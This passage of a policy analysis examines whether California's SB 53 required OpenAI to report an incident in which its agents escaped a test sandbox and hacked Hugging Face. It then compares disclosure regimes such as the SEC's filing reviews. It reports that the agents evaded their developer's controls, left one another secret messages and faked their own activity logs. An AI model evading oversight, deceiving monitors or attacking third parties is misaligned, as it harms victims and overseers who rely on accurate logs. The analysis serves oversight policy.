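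Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the state knew about the summer's incidents because companies had chosen to disclose them, not because they were required to. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that silence from other developers, such as Google DeepMind and xAI, does not show that they have had no similar incidents. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

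### Why OpenAI did not have to file

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) is the fullest public analysis of whether the law applied. Arnold and Llerena were less certain than Cal OES and thought it far from clear that the hack met the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois.

Three of the four reportable categories do not apply because they require harm that did not occur. The July events fit the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" well, but SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

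The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An incident must meet all three of its conditions to qualify.

**Deceptive techniques.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and went after stolen answers, which looks like cheating. Arnold and Llerena noted that this could also be described as a system using every available means to finish its task, and that public reporting in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear case of deceiving a monitor, so this condition looks much easier to satisfy now than it did when Snow testified.

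Another condition is that the behavior occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This excludes only tests meant to provoke the deception itself, such as giving a model a reason to lie to see whether it does. The hack began during an OpenAI evaluation, and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company, so they thought this condition was arguably met too.

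The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must have materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argued that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm described in SB 53. They conceded that better hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models. If every improvement counted, the word "materially" would add nothing. However, the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes two things the agents did: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. A regulator could reasonably conclude that seeing both at once, at this scale, raised the estimated risk of a later disaster. SB 53 provides no way to measure the increase, so the answer depends heavily on who is deciding.

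The developer is the first to decide whether a report is due, because it has to choose whether to file. At the hearing, OpenAI's Lindsay declined to give a firm legal classification while the company was still investigating. Snow, whose agency would have received the report, seemed surer that none was due, although he introduced the point as something Bauer-Kahan had already mentioned and did not go through the definition.

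It is unclear whether anyone at the hearing was using the full definition. The background paper for legislators listed death, bodily injury and more than $1 billion in damage as the outcomes that companies must report, but omitted deception, the only category that could have applied. Bauer-Kahan described loss of control as requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, when a single injury would be enough, and Snow did not correct her.

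If the deception category applied, OpenAI was already late. It knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were responsible, so its 15 days would have run out by 5 August, before the hearing. A penalty now seems unlikely, since the company could point to the state's statement that the threshold had not been met.

Under the state's interpretation of the law, OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Cal OES therefore had no report to read, and neither a duty to review reports nor more specialist staff would have changed that. More skilled reviewers might have challenged the agency's interpretation of the reporting threshold, but they would have had to rely on news coverage.

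A mandatory report would not have told officials much either, because SB 53 requires it to contain so little. Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings and when it planned to resume testing. They also found the law circular, because a company must provide details only if an incident involved deception or shows a higher risk, and officials often cannot tell whether either is true without those details. They propose making events such as loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed, and giving agencies the power to investigate.

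The internal-use summary is the only filing that might have helped if someone had read it. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving in similar ways for weeks before the hack, and according to Mission Local, the first irregular activity the company detected was in May. A summary sent in June could have mentioned this. But SB 53 does not require summaries to describe incidents, and nobody outside OpenAI and Cal OES knows whether Cal OES received a summary or what was in it.

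### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a model without following its own framework. The group based its claim on documents that anyone could download. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI disputed the allegation and that the case could become the first test of the law.

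The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

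OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. According to the company's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53 but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

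Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

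The two disagreements were over whether the framework required the safeguards and whether the model had long-range autonomy. Reading the framework could settle the first, and an official could have asked OpenAI about it in a single letter. Settling the second would take the test results and someone able to judge whether the substitute tests were any good.

I think the weakest part of OpenAI's position is the timing of its explanation. SB 53 lets a company change its framework almost at will, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a company that finds a rule ambiguous can rewrite it before a release. OpenAI instead explained its rule in the document announcing the model the rule might have applied to. That does not prove a violation, and OpenAI may have meant the rule that way all along, but a framework does little to bind a company that can decide what it means on release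 day.

No agency gave a public answer on the substance. A representative of the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for that policy, but it means that outsiders cannot tell whether a complaint is under investigation, was read and rejected by a lawyer, or was never opened. Cal OES was not involved because it does not receive frameworks.

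Unlike in the Hugging Face hack, the documents existed and someone had read them. OpenAI had published its framework and its safety report, and a small group had compared them within days of the release, but no official had a duty to reply.

### How the state and OpenAI responded

The state first responded to the hack by defending the law. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and there is a case for a high threshold. Reports of incidents unrelated to frontier models, such as a criminal breaking into an AI company's payroll system, could easily overwhelm a two-person office. But few critics were asking for every incident to be reported. They wanted to hear about models that escape their developer's control and attack someone else, which is a much smaller set of incidents.

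Snow was more flexible at the hearing, saying Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if the thresholds needed to change. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, pointed out that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, so lowering the harm threshold alone would not necessarily have brought that case under SB 53. She suggested looking at the computing threshold as well.

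In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Later that summer, he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the hack if Newsom had signed it. The Governor's office responded that SB 53 was designed to adapt as threats changed.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack, Mission Local reported. His office, which had refused in February to confirm or deny an investigation, can evidently speak publicly about a case when it wants to. Bonta's inquiry also shows that the state can investigate an incident that the company had no duty to report. But it started after the hack had made headlines around the world, and reporting laws are supposed to alert officials earlier.

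On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

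OpenAI's definition would cover the July hack without any argument about deception or catastrophic risk, which makes it far easier to apply than the existing one. But it would miss some worrying events, such as an agent escaping its test environment without accessing another company's systems. The proposal focused on what developers should monitor and did not suggest that the state should do more with what they find.

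Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives because it had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the new rules could also protect OpenAI from competitors. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that teams, technology, internal policies and review committees all slow development, and that the added costs would fall on smaller newcomers. He added that the protections might still be necessary. His objection has less force while the law applies only to developers training models above 10^26 operations, since few of those developers are small. It would matter more if California lowered that threshold, as Guru suggested.

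The request came in the last days of the legislative session. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An executive order can direct agencies but cannot change a statute, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to widen the definition of an incident. Making future hacks like the Hugging Face one reportable will therefore probably take a new law, as would the broader reporting the state recommended in November.

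Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, so Newsom could presumably instruct it, without a legislative vote, to read every internal-use summary within a month and record its conclusions. The office would need staff to do this.

The first official account of any of this will be in Cal OES's annual incident report, which is not due until 1 January 2027. If the agency keeps its position on the threshold, the report will not include the Hugging Face hack.

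Legislators will rely on Cal OES to describe its own performance, which has caused problems before. In the March agenda that listed the SB 53 positions, staff of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review noted that Cal OES's earlier updates on replacing the state's 911 system had omitted or understated significant problems. That project had slipped from 2022 to 2030. A different division runs it, but its updates also went to the Legislature, and legislators could at least call dispatch centers to check them.

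## How mandated filings went unread in other fields

California's system is less than a year old, so older disclosure laws offer better evidence of how filings go unread. British companies posted statements about slavery on their websites and had nobody to send them to. New York City waited for complaints about hiring software, but hardly anyone complained. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put warnings about dangerous chemicals into a database that some of its own scientists found hard to search. American banks send the government millions more reports than investigators can open.

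### Statements with no recipient

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover above £36 million. Each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains. Browne Jacobson's *Final Report on review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2019) explains that a company can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The company publishes the statement on its own website, and the act did not assign any public body to collect it.

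Four years after the UK passed the Modern Slavery Act 2015, the final report of a government-commissioned review estimated that about 40% of eligible companies were "not complying with the legislation at all", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK govt. publishes independent review of Modern Slavery Act* (2019). But the law firm Irwin Mitchell, in *Government publishes final report following Modern Slavery Act 2015 independent review*, said the 40% included companies with a defective statement as well as those with none. The firm also noted that the government had taken no enforcement action against anyone.

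The lack of a recipient for the statements was only one cause. An earlier report from the same review, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, also attributed the problem to the lack of enforcement and penalties and to confusion about what companies had to report. But a recipient would have made these other problems easier to see. To find out which companies had published nothing, an official had to work out which ones the law covered and then visit their websites one at a time. Because nobody was reading the statements, a company could skip publishing one with little risk of being noticed.

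The review recommended a free central repository, yearly monitoring by the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner and a body to enforce the law. It also recommended that companies no longer be allowed to comply by reporting that they had done nothing. The government had already told businesses that it would audit all the statements from 31 March 2019 and publish a list of offenders, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modern slavery statements*. In 2021 it opened a voluntary online registry. The number of entries doesn't measure compliance, because a company missing from the registry may have posted a compliant statement on its own site.

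### Complaints that never came

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, mostly in response to complaints.

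In the first two years of enforcing New York City's AI hiring law, the responsible city department received two complaints about AI hiring tools, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, described in Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason is that complaining was difficult. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with a complaint, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

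Better phone routing would not have helped most applicants, though, because they had no way of knowing they had anything to complain about. Unlike a tenant whose heating is off, a rejected applicant can't tell whether software made the decision, or whether the employer gave its output enough weight for the law to apply. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does.

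This discretion also kept outsiders from identifying violations. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might be breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is lawful.

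The department did review the audits posted by 32 companies, taken from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. All of these companies had published something, so the sample is little help in assessing employers that had published nothing.

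The 17 are only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them all, but the gap is too large to explain by disagreement over a few borderline cases. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither in making these decisions. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it.

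*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. That defence is circular, because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of violations that the victims can't detect. The department accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations and part of another, but it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

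The department may be changing its approach. Under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026, it has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would run a complaint portal, review the complaints and recommend enforcement. The portal would fix the misrouted calls, but applicants would still have to suspect a problem before they could use it.

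### Warnings that staff could not easily search

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical company must tell the EPA immediately if it learns that one of its products may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA expects the notice within 30 days. Unlike the British statements, these notices go to an agency that employs scientists.

The EPA used to post non-confidential versions of substantial-risk notices in ChemView, a public database, including 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) found that the agency had received at least 1,240 notices since January 2019 and posted only one. The notices described harms such as cancer and brain damage.

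In *EPA Re-initiates Publication of Chemical Health and Safety Notices to ChemView*, the EPA (2022) explained that a single employee had posted the notices, largely by hand, and had retired in December 2018. The colleagues who might have taken over were busy with other work. According to the Intercept, some had moved to work on an online tool that lets chemical companies follow their applications through the approval process, which staff called the "pizza tracker". The EPA denied that it had shifted funding specifically for the tool. Companies waiting for approval had a reason to press for faster service, while few people outside the agency knew which warnings had not been posted.

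Accounts differ on whether the EPA's own scientists read the notices. Two of them told the Intercept anonymously that the notices went into a hard-to-search internal system and did not appear in the databases risk assessors used most. "We don't look at them," one said. The EPA rejected this account, saying that staff promptly reviewed each notice to judge how worrying it was and that assessors routinely used the notices. But it conceded that parts of the internal system could be "cumbersome", especially for less experienced assessors.

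Both accounts could be largely true. The EPA says assessors with current clearance for confidential business information can see electronic notices as soon as they arrive. Staff then enter details such as the dose and the species tested. Staff could do all of this and look at a notice briefly on arrival, and it could still never reach the scientist assessing a similar chemical three years later. Neither side said how many notices assessors had opened.

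In an earlier, better-documented case, DuPont sent the EPA 16 notices between 2006 and 2013 about GenX, a chemical it had introduced to replace one linked to cancer and thyroid disease. In laboratory tests, GenX had caused many of the same problems. The notices were in ChemView, a searchable public database, but nobody had the job of searching it. When the Intercept wrote about the notices in 2016, the EPA had not announced them and appeared to be unaware of them. The agency published toxicity assessments of GenX in October 2021, based largely on DuPont's notices. By then the chemical had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

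The EPA has since cleared much of the publication backlog. It resumed posting in January 2022 and had published 3,900 notices by November, more than 3,300 of them from 2019 through 2021 (EPA, 2022, *EPA Publishes Thousands of Additional TSCA Risk, New Chemicals Submissions*). The count for those three years is far higher than the Intercept's minimum, perhaps because the EPA was counting records and one notice can produce several. The agency now aims to post complete notices within a week.

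This helped readers outside the agency more than those inside it. In 2021 the EPA said a lack of resources had delayed its plans to modernise the internal system, and neither of the 2022 announcements reported progress. The agency could also let public posting lapse again, because the law does not require it, as the EPA pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021).

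### More reports than anyone can open

US banks and other financial firms must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime. FinCEN received 4.3 million reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Even at ten minutes each, reviewing a year's reports would take about 400 full-time analysts.

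The share of these reports that anyone uses is hard to establish. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on their use of bank reports. Good figures exist for currency transaction reports, which banks must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The share is probably higher for suspicious activity reports, since a bank employee has already flagged the transaction as odd, but GAO's figure can't show how much higher.

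The cash reports also show how a badly chosen threshold creates excess filings. Most of the reports exist because the Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation, rather than because crime has grown. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972, equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. The GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

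Some law enforcement agencies that might use the reports can't easily get them. More than 85% of federal agencies had direct access to the database in 2020, compared with 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. The others could request individual reports, but GAO (2020) warned that some of them might be underusing the reports and harming their own investigations. In a 2019 report, also titled *Bank Secrecy Act*, the GAO found that the government did not consistently tell banks which reports had been useful, and a bank without that feedback has no basis for deciding which reports to leave out.

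### Can someone search the reports later?

FinCEN keeps reports in a database that investigators search when they need to, rather than trying to have every report read on arrival. A report left unopened for three years can still lead an investigator to a hidden account. As a searchable archive, the system works fairly well. Authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches of bank filings in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the filings in 94% of their cases, and 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one filing linked to the main subject.

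The number of searches overstates how much reading goes on. About 61.4 million searches came through systems that certain federal agencies have connected to the data. Many of these searches were presumably automated, and a search can return nothing. Only 11.7% of the investigations the IRS opened that year began with a bank filing. Far more often, investigators already had a suspect and used the filings to learn more about that person.

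The bank example is a limited guide to safety disclosures. Searching works well when the investigator has a name or an account number to start from, whereas a warning about a new danger is most valuable before anyone knows what to search for. DuPont's notices were excellent evidence when the EPA assessed GenX in 2021, but by then it was too late to warn the people who had been drinking the water.

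An archive of AI filings would still be worth having. If a model caused a disaster in 2028, investigators could read every summary its developer had filed and check whether the company had known about the danger. A developer that expects this has a reason to be honest now, even if it doubts that anyone will read the filings this year. But this deters only companies that care about a future investigation, and the investigation would come after the sort of harm the AI laws are meant to prevent.

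### Why filers may send too much

People can also benefit from sending more information than the recipient can process. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, law professor Wagner (2010) argues that US administrative law encourages participants to give agencies too much information rather than too little. Wagner calls the result "information capture", in which some parties gain control over an agency's decisions by making the information behind them too burdensome for others to process. The "filter failure" is that Congress and the courts never required anyone to cut the material down.

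The argument concerns how agencies write regulations. An agency proposes a rule, invites comments and must address every significant point, or a court may strike the rule down. A company that leaves an argument out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later, so its lawyers include everything. The agency then spends its time answering whoever sent the most technical material. Groups with fewer experts can't keep up and drop out, and only a few well-informed insiders can follow the decision. This can happen without anyone lying or even intending to confuse the agency.

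Disclosure laws differ in that an agency usually has no duty to answer a filing, but the filer's incentives can be just as lopsided. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank, which had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions. An unnecessary report takes only staff time to write. A compliance officer who is unsure about a transaction will sensibly report it, and across thousands of firms that caution helps produce 4.8 million reports.

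AI developers face a similar imbalance. California's SB 53 penalises large developers for missing documents and false statements but sets no limit on length. Suppose Northfield, the fictional developer whose agent switched off its own log, mentions the eleven-day gap on page 140 of a 200-page internal-use summary. Northfield has then disclosed the gap, and if Cal OES complained a year later that nobody had pointed it out, Northfield could answer that the agency had known all along.

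Long filings aren't necessarily a tactic, since testing a frontier model is complicated and outside experts usually want more detail. Every extra claim also carries some risk for the company, because somebody might later show it to be false. That risk is small, however, if nobody at the agency has time to read the whole filing.

### Which AI disclosures are exposed

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, which is also the weakness of the British slavery statements. The problem is much less serious here because there are few developers. An official could find all the large developers' frameworks in an afternoon and would notice if one was missing. Smaller developers are harder to check because they may have crossed the computing threshold without anyone outside knowing. If such a company publishes no transparency report, the public can't tell whether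 it broke the law or never had to publish one. The student investigators in New York had the same problem.

In practice, outsiders' complaints are also the main check on whether large developers follow their frameworks. Complaints have worked better here than they did for hiring software, as the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI showed. Specialist groups watch these companies closely, while nobody watched the average New York employer that way. But these groups can complain only about what they can see, and the test results behind a framework stay inside the company. Illinois developers must publish audit reports from 2028, but officials may miss most of what is wrong with them, as officials in New York did with hiring software audits.

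Critical safety incident reports are the only kind that agencies must review, so the main risk is that companies don't file them. If Cal OES receives none, that could mean that nothing happened or that no company thought its incident counted. Legislators could cause agencies to receive too many reports by carelessly widening the definition of an incident, as the $10,000 threshold for banks' cash transaction reports shows. Even then, a handful of developers would probably file far fewer reports than banks do. Reports from the public are more likely to pile up, since anyone can send one.

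Internal-use risk summaries are the filings most at risk of going unread. An agency receives them, as the EPA receives its chemical notices, but it has no express duty to review them and no standard format that would make it easy to compare companies. Cal OES requested only two positions, so one departure could interrupt the reading, just as one retirement stopped the EPA's posting. Outsiders have not seen the summaries, so they cannot complain about them.

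At the high end for California, Cal OES would receive 32 summaries a year. FinCEN receives about that many suspicious activity reports every four minutes. One qualified person spending two working days on each summary could read them all in about three months, so the workload would not be a good excuse for leaving them unread.

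## How the SEC reviews company filings

The SEC reviews filings on a far larger scale than any AI law would need. Its staff review about 3,350 annual reports a year, and federal law requires them to review every company at least once every three years. Congress imposed that requirement in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had filed three years of annual reports the staff never reviewed.

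### Enron's unreviewed reports

When Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, it was the largest US company ever to have done so. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, found that the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews company filings, had reviewed four of Enron's annual reports in the previous decade. These were the reports for 1991, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and the division reviewed the last three only because Enron or its affiliates had an acquisition or a share offering pending. It finished reviewing the 1997 report in February 1999 and never reviewed the reports for 1998, 1999 and 2000.

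Enron's case was typical. In fiscal 2001 the division reviewed 2,280 of the 14,600 annual reports it received, or 16%, and about 9,200 of the 17,300 public companies had gone three years without a review. The SEC aimed to review every company once every three years, but it gave priority to initial public offerings, examining 805 such filings in 1995 and 1,350 in 2000. Staff used the remaining time for annual reports and did not even screen many of them to decide whether to review them.

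Footnote 16 of Enron's 2000 report contained seven paragraphs on deals between Enron and an unnamed "related party". A reader had to consult a different filing to learn that the senior officer involved was Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer. In one deal, Enron sold the related party some unused fibre-optic capacity for $100 million and recorded a $67 million profit. The buyer accepted that price because Enron had promised to cover its investors' losses if the asset lost value. Everyone the committee's staff consulted, including people at the SEC, agreed that related-party deals generally merit further inquiry.

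Enron filed its 2000 report in April 2001, eight months before its bankruptcy. At the SEC's usual pace, a review of that report would probably only have hastened the collapse, and the committee's staff did not claim that reading the footnote would have saved the company. Regular reviews over several years would have given the SEC a better chance of spotting the problems while they were still small.

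### The three-year rule

By the time the committee's staff reported in October 2002, Congress had already turned the SEC's goal into a duty. Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, requires the SEC to review companies' disclosures "on a regular and systematic basis". The SEC may not leave any company that files regular reports unreviewed for more than three years. When it schedules reviews, it must also consider six factors, which Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) reproduces:

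- whether the company has issued material corrections to its past financial results;
- whether its share price is much more volatile than other companies';
- whether it is among the largest companies by market value;
- whether it is an emerging company with a disparity between its share price and its earnings;
- whether its operations significantly affect an important sector of the economy;
- anything else the SEC considers relevant.

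The three-year limit alone would not have forced a review of Enron before it collapsed. SEC staff had completed their last review in February 1999, so the next one was not due until early 2002. They had marked Enron's 2001 report for review, but the company collapsed before filing it. The selection factors would have been more useful, since Enron was very large and had become central to energy trading. But the SEC only has to consider the factors, so it could have weighed all six and still waited until 2002 to review Enron.

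The limit also allows almost four years between reviews, because the SEC interprets it as one review in any three consecutive government fiscal years, which run from October to September. If staff reviewed a company in October 2022, at the start of fiscal 2023, they could wait until September 2026, the last month of fiscal 2026, to review it again. The SEC was still working from a draft of this interpretation in 2025, 23 years after the act, according to *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025), an audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General.

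### The steps from selection to publication

Each year, staff list the companies due for review under the three-year rule and the ones they could choose to review early. The SEC doesn't disclose its criteria beyond the factors in the statute, presumably so that companies can't write their filings to avoid attention. Nine offices review the filings, each covering an industry such as life sciences, real estate or crypto assets. An examiner who reads many filings from one industry is more likely to notice when a company handles something differently from its competitors.

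The staff then decide how much to read. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes three levels:

- A full review covers the entire filing.
- A financial statement review covers the accounts and the related explanations, including management's own discussion of the results.
- A targeted review covers one or more specific issues.

When the SEC reviews an annual report, it normally does at least a financial statement review, and full reviews are uncommon. Two of the nine offices, life sciences and energy and transportation, completed no full reviews of annual reports in fiscal 2023 or 2024.

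Cooley's *Corp Fin summary of SEC review process* explains that in most cases one examiner reads the filing and a second person reviews the work for consistency. They send the company a comment letter if they think more information would be material to understanding the company's circumstances and to an investor's decision. Many reviews end without a letter. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, comments on annual reports most often concerned management's discussion of results, financial measures that depart from standard accounting rules, and foreign ownership of companies based in China.

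In a comment, SEC staff can ask the company to explain something, correct the filing, or use different wording in its next one. The letter lists the names and phone numbers of the staff involved, so a company that doesn't understand a question can call them.

Staff usually ask for a written reply within ten business days, though they may allow longer. A company that disagrees with the criticism can explain why its disclosure is already adequate, which often settles the matter, or ask more senior officials to reconsider, up to the division's director. If the reply leaves something unresolved, the staff write again, and there is no fixed number of rounds.

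Once the staff are satisfied with an annual report, they send the company a letter saying the review is complete. At least 20 business days later, the SEC publishes its letters and the company's replies on EDGAR, its public filing database. Investors can then see what worried the staff and how the company answered, and other companies can learn what to expect.

If a company's offering documents fall far short of the requirements, SEC staff decline to review them until the company fixes them. Examiners therefore don't have to spend weeks improving documents that the company should have finished before filing. Since June 2018, the SEC has published the letters announcing these refusals shortly after sending them.

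### Two exchanges with Enron

In one of Enron's earlier reviews, in 1992, SEC staff read its entire annual report for 1991. They wanted more information about its potential liability for cleaning up pollution, and they also had concerns about its discussion of net cash flows. They sent a letter that autumn and two more later, and Enron answered all three.

The SEC staff at first agreed that Enron could make certain changes in later filings instead of amending its 1991 report. Enron then decided to spin off an oil-trading subsidiary, which meant it had to amend the report anyway, and it included "substantially all" of the changes the staff had asked for. The SEC did not routinely post such letters online at the time, but the Senate committee's staff published an account of the exchange.

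A second exchange shows that unresolved comments can hold up a company's sale of securities, which gives companies a reason to answer. On 16 September 1998, SEC staff sent Enron 15 comments on its 1997 report. Two concerned how Enron described the market risks of its trading business, and in another the staff asked whether Enron had put some oil and gas exploration costs in the right part of its cash flow statement. Enron had still not replied almost four months later, when it filed to sell securities on 12 January 1999. The staff told Enron that the filing could not take effect until it had resolved their comments, and Enron replied on 14 January.

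SEC staff have the most influence when a company wants to raise money. A company with no offering planned has less to lose by delaying, although it may need the SEC's cooperation later. Larger companies must tell investors in their annual reports about material comments left unresolved for about six months or more. As a last resort, the staff can refer a suspicious filing to the SEC's Division of Enforcement. In 2002, officials in both divisions told the Senate committee's staff that such referrals made up a small part of the enforcement caseload.

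### Staff and coverage

The SEC now reviews a much larger share of companies than it did before Enron collapsed.

| | Fiscal 2001 | Fiscal 2023 and 2024, yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Public companies filing reports | About 17,300 | More than 7,400 |
| Annual reports reviewed | 2,280 | About 3,350 |
| Share reviewed | 16% of annual reports | About 45% of companies |
| Staff | About 330 | Just under 300 |

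The staff figures are not perfectly comparable, because the older one, from 2002, covers the whole division and the newer one covers only the review program. Even so, much of the improvement in coverage came from the fall in the number of companies. If the SEC had reviewed 3,350 companies in 2001, when there were 17,300, it would have covered only 19% of them.

Besides annual reports, the staff screened 9,531 filings connected with transactions such as share sales and mergers over fiscal 2023 and 2024, and reviewed 3,352 of them. Counting both kinds, the program completed about 17 reviews a year per employee. That average includes managers and support staff, and a single review can involve two readers and several rounds of letters.

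The inspector general's auditors found that the SEC met its three-year duty in both years, but they found weaknesses in how it chose which companies to review early. Only one of the nine offices consistently recorded its reasons. The internal guidance on the statute's six factors had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only one of them, market value. The SEC had not defined, for example, how much a share price must move to count as significantly volatile. The auditors also examined 43 reviews of annual reports and found that staff had documented the scope of only about 40% of the reviews.

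Managers told the auditors that the office heads had long experience in judging risk, which may be true. But without written reasons, their choices are hard to check, and the reasons are lost when an experienced official retires. The missing records don't prove that anyone chose badly. In February 2025, more than a third of the program's staff were eligible for retirement or early retirement. The SEC accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations and planned to have staff record their reasons for early reviews under a policy due by February 2026.

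#### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Between February and the August 2025 audit, 27 of the review program's 299 employees left or agreed to leave. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) gives staffing figures for the whole Division of Corporation Finance, which also writes rules and advises companies. The division had the equivalent of 429 full-time staff in 2024 and 406 in 2025, and the SEC requested 369 for 2026, 14% fewer than in 2024.

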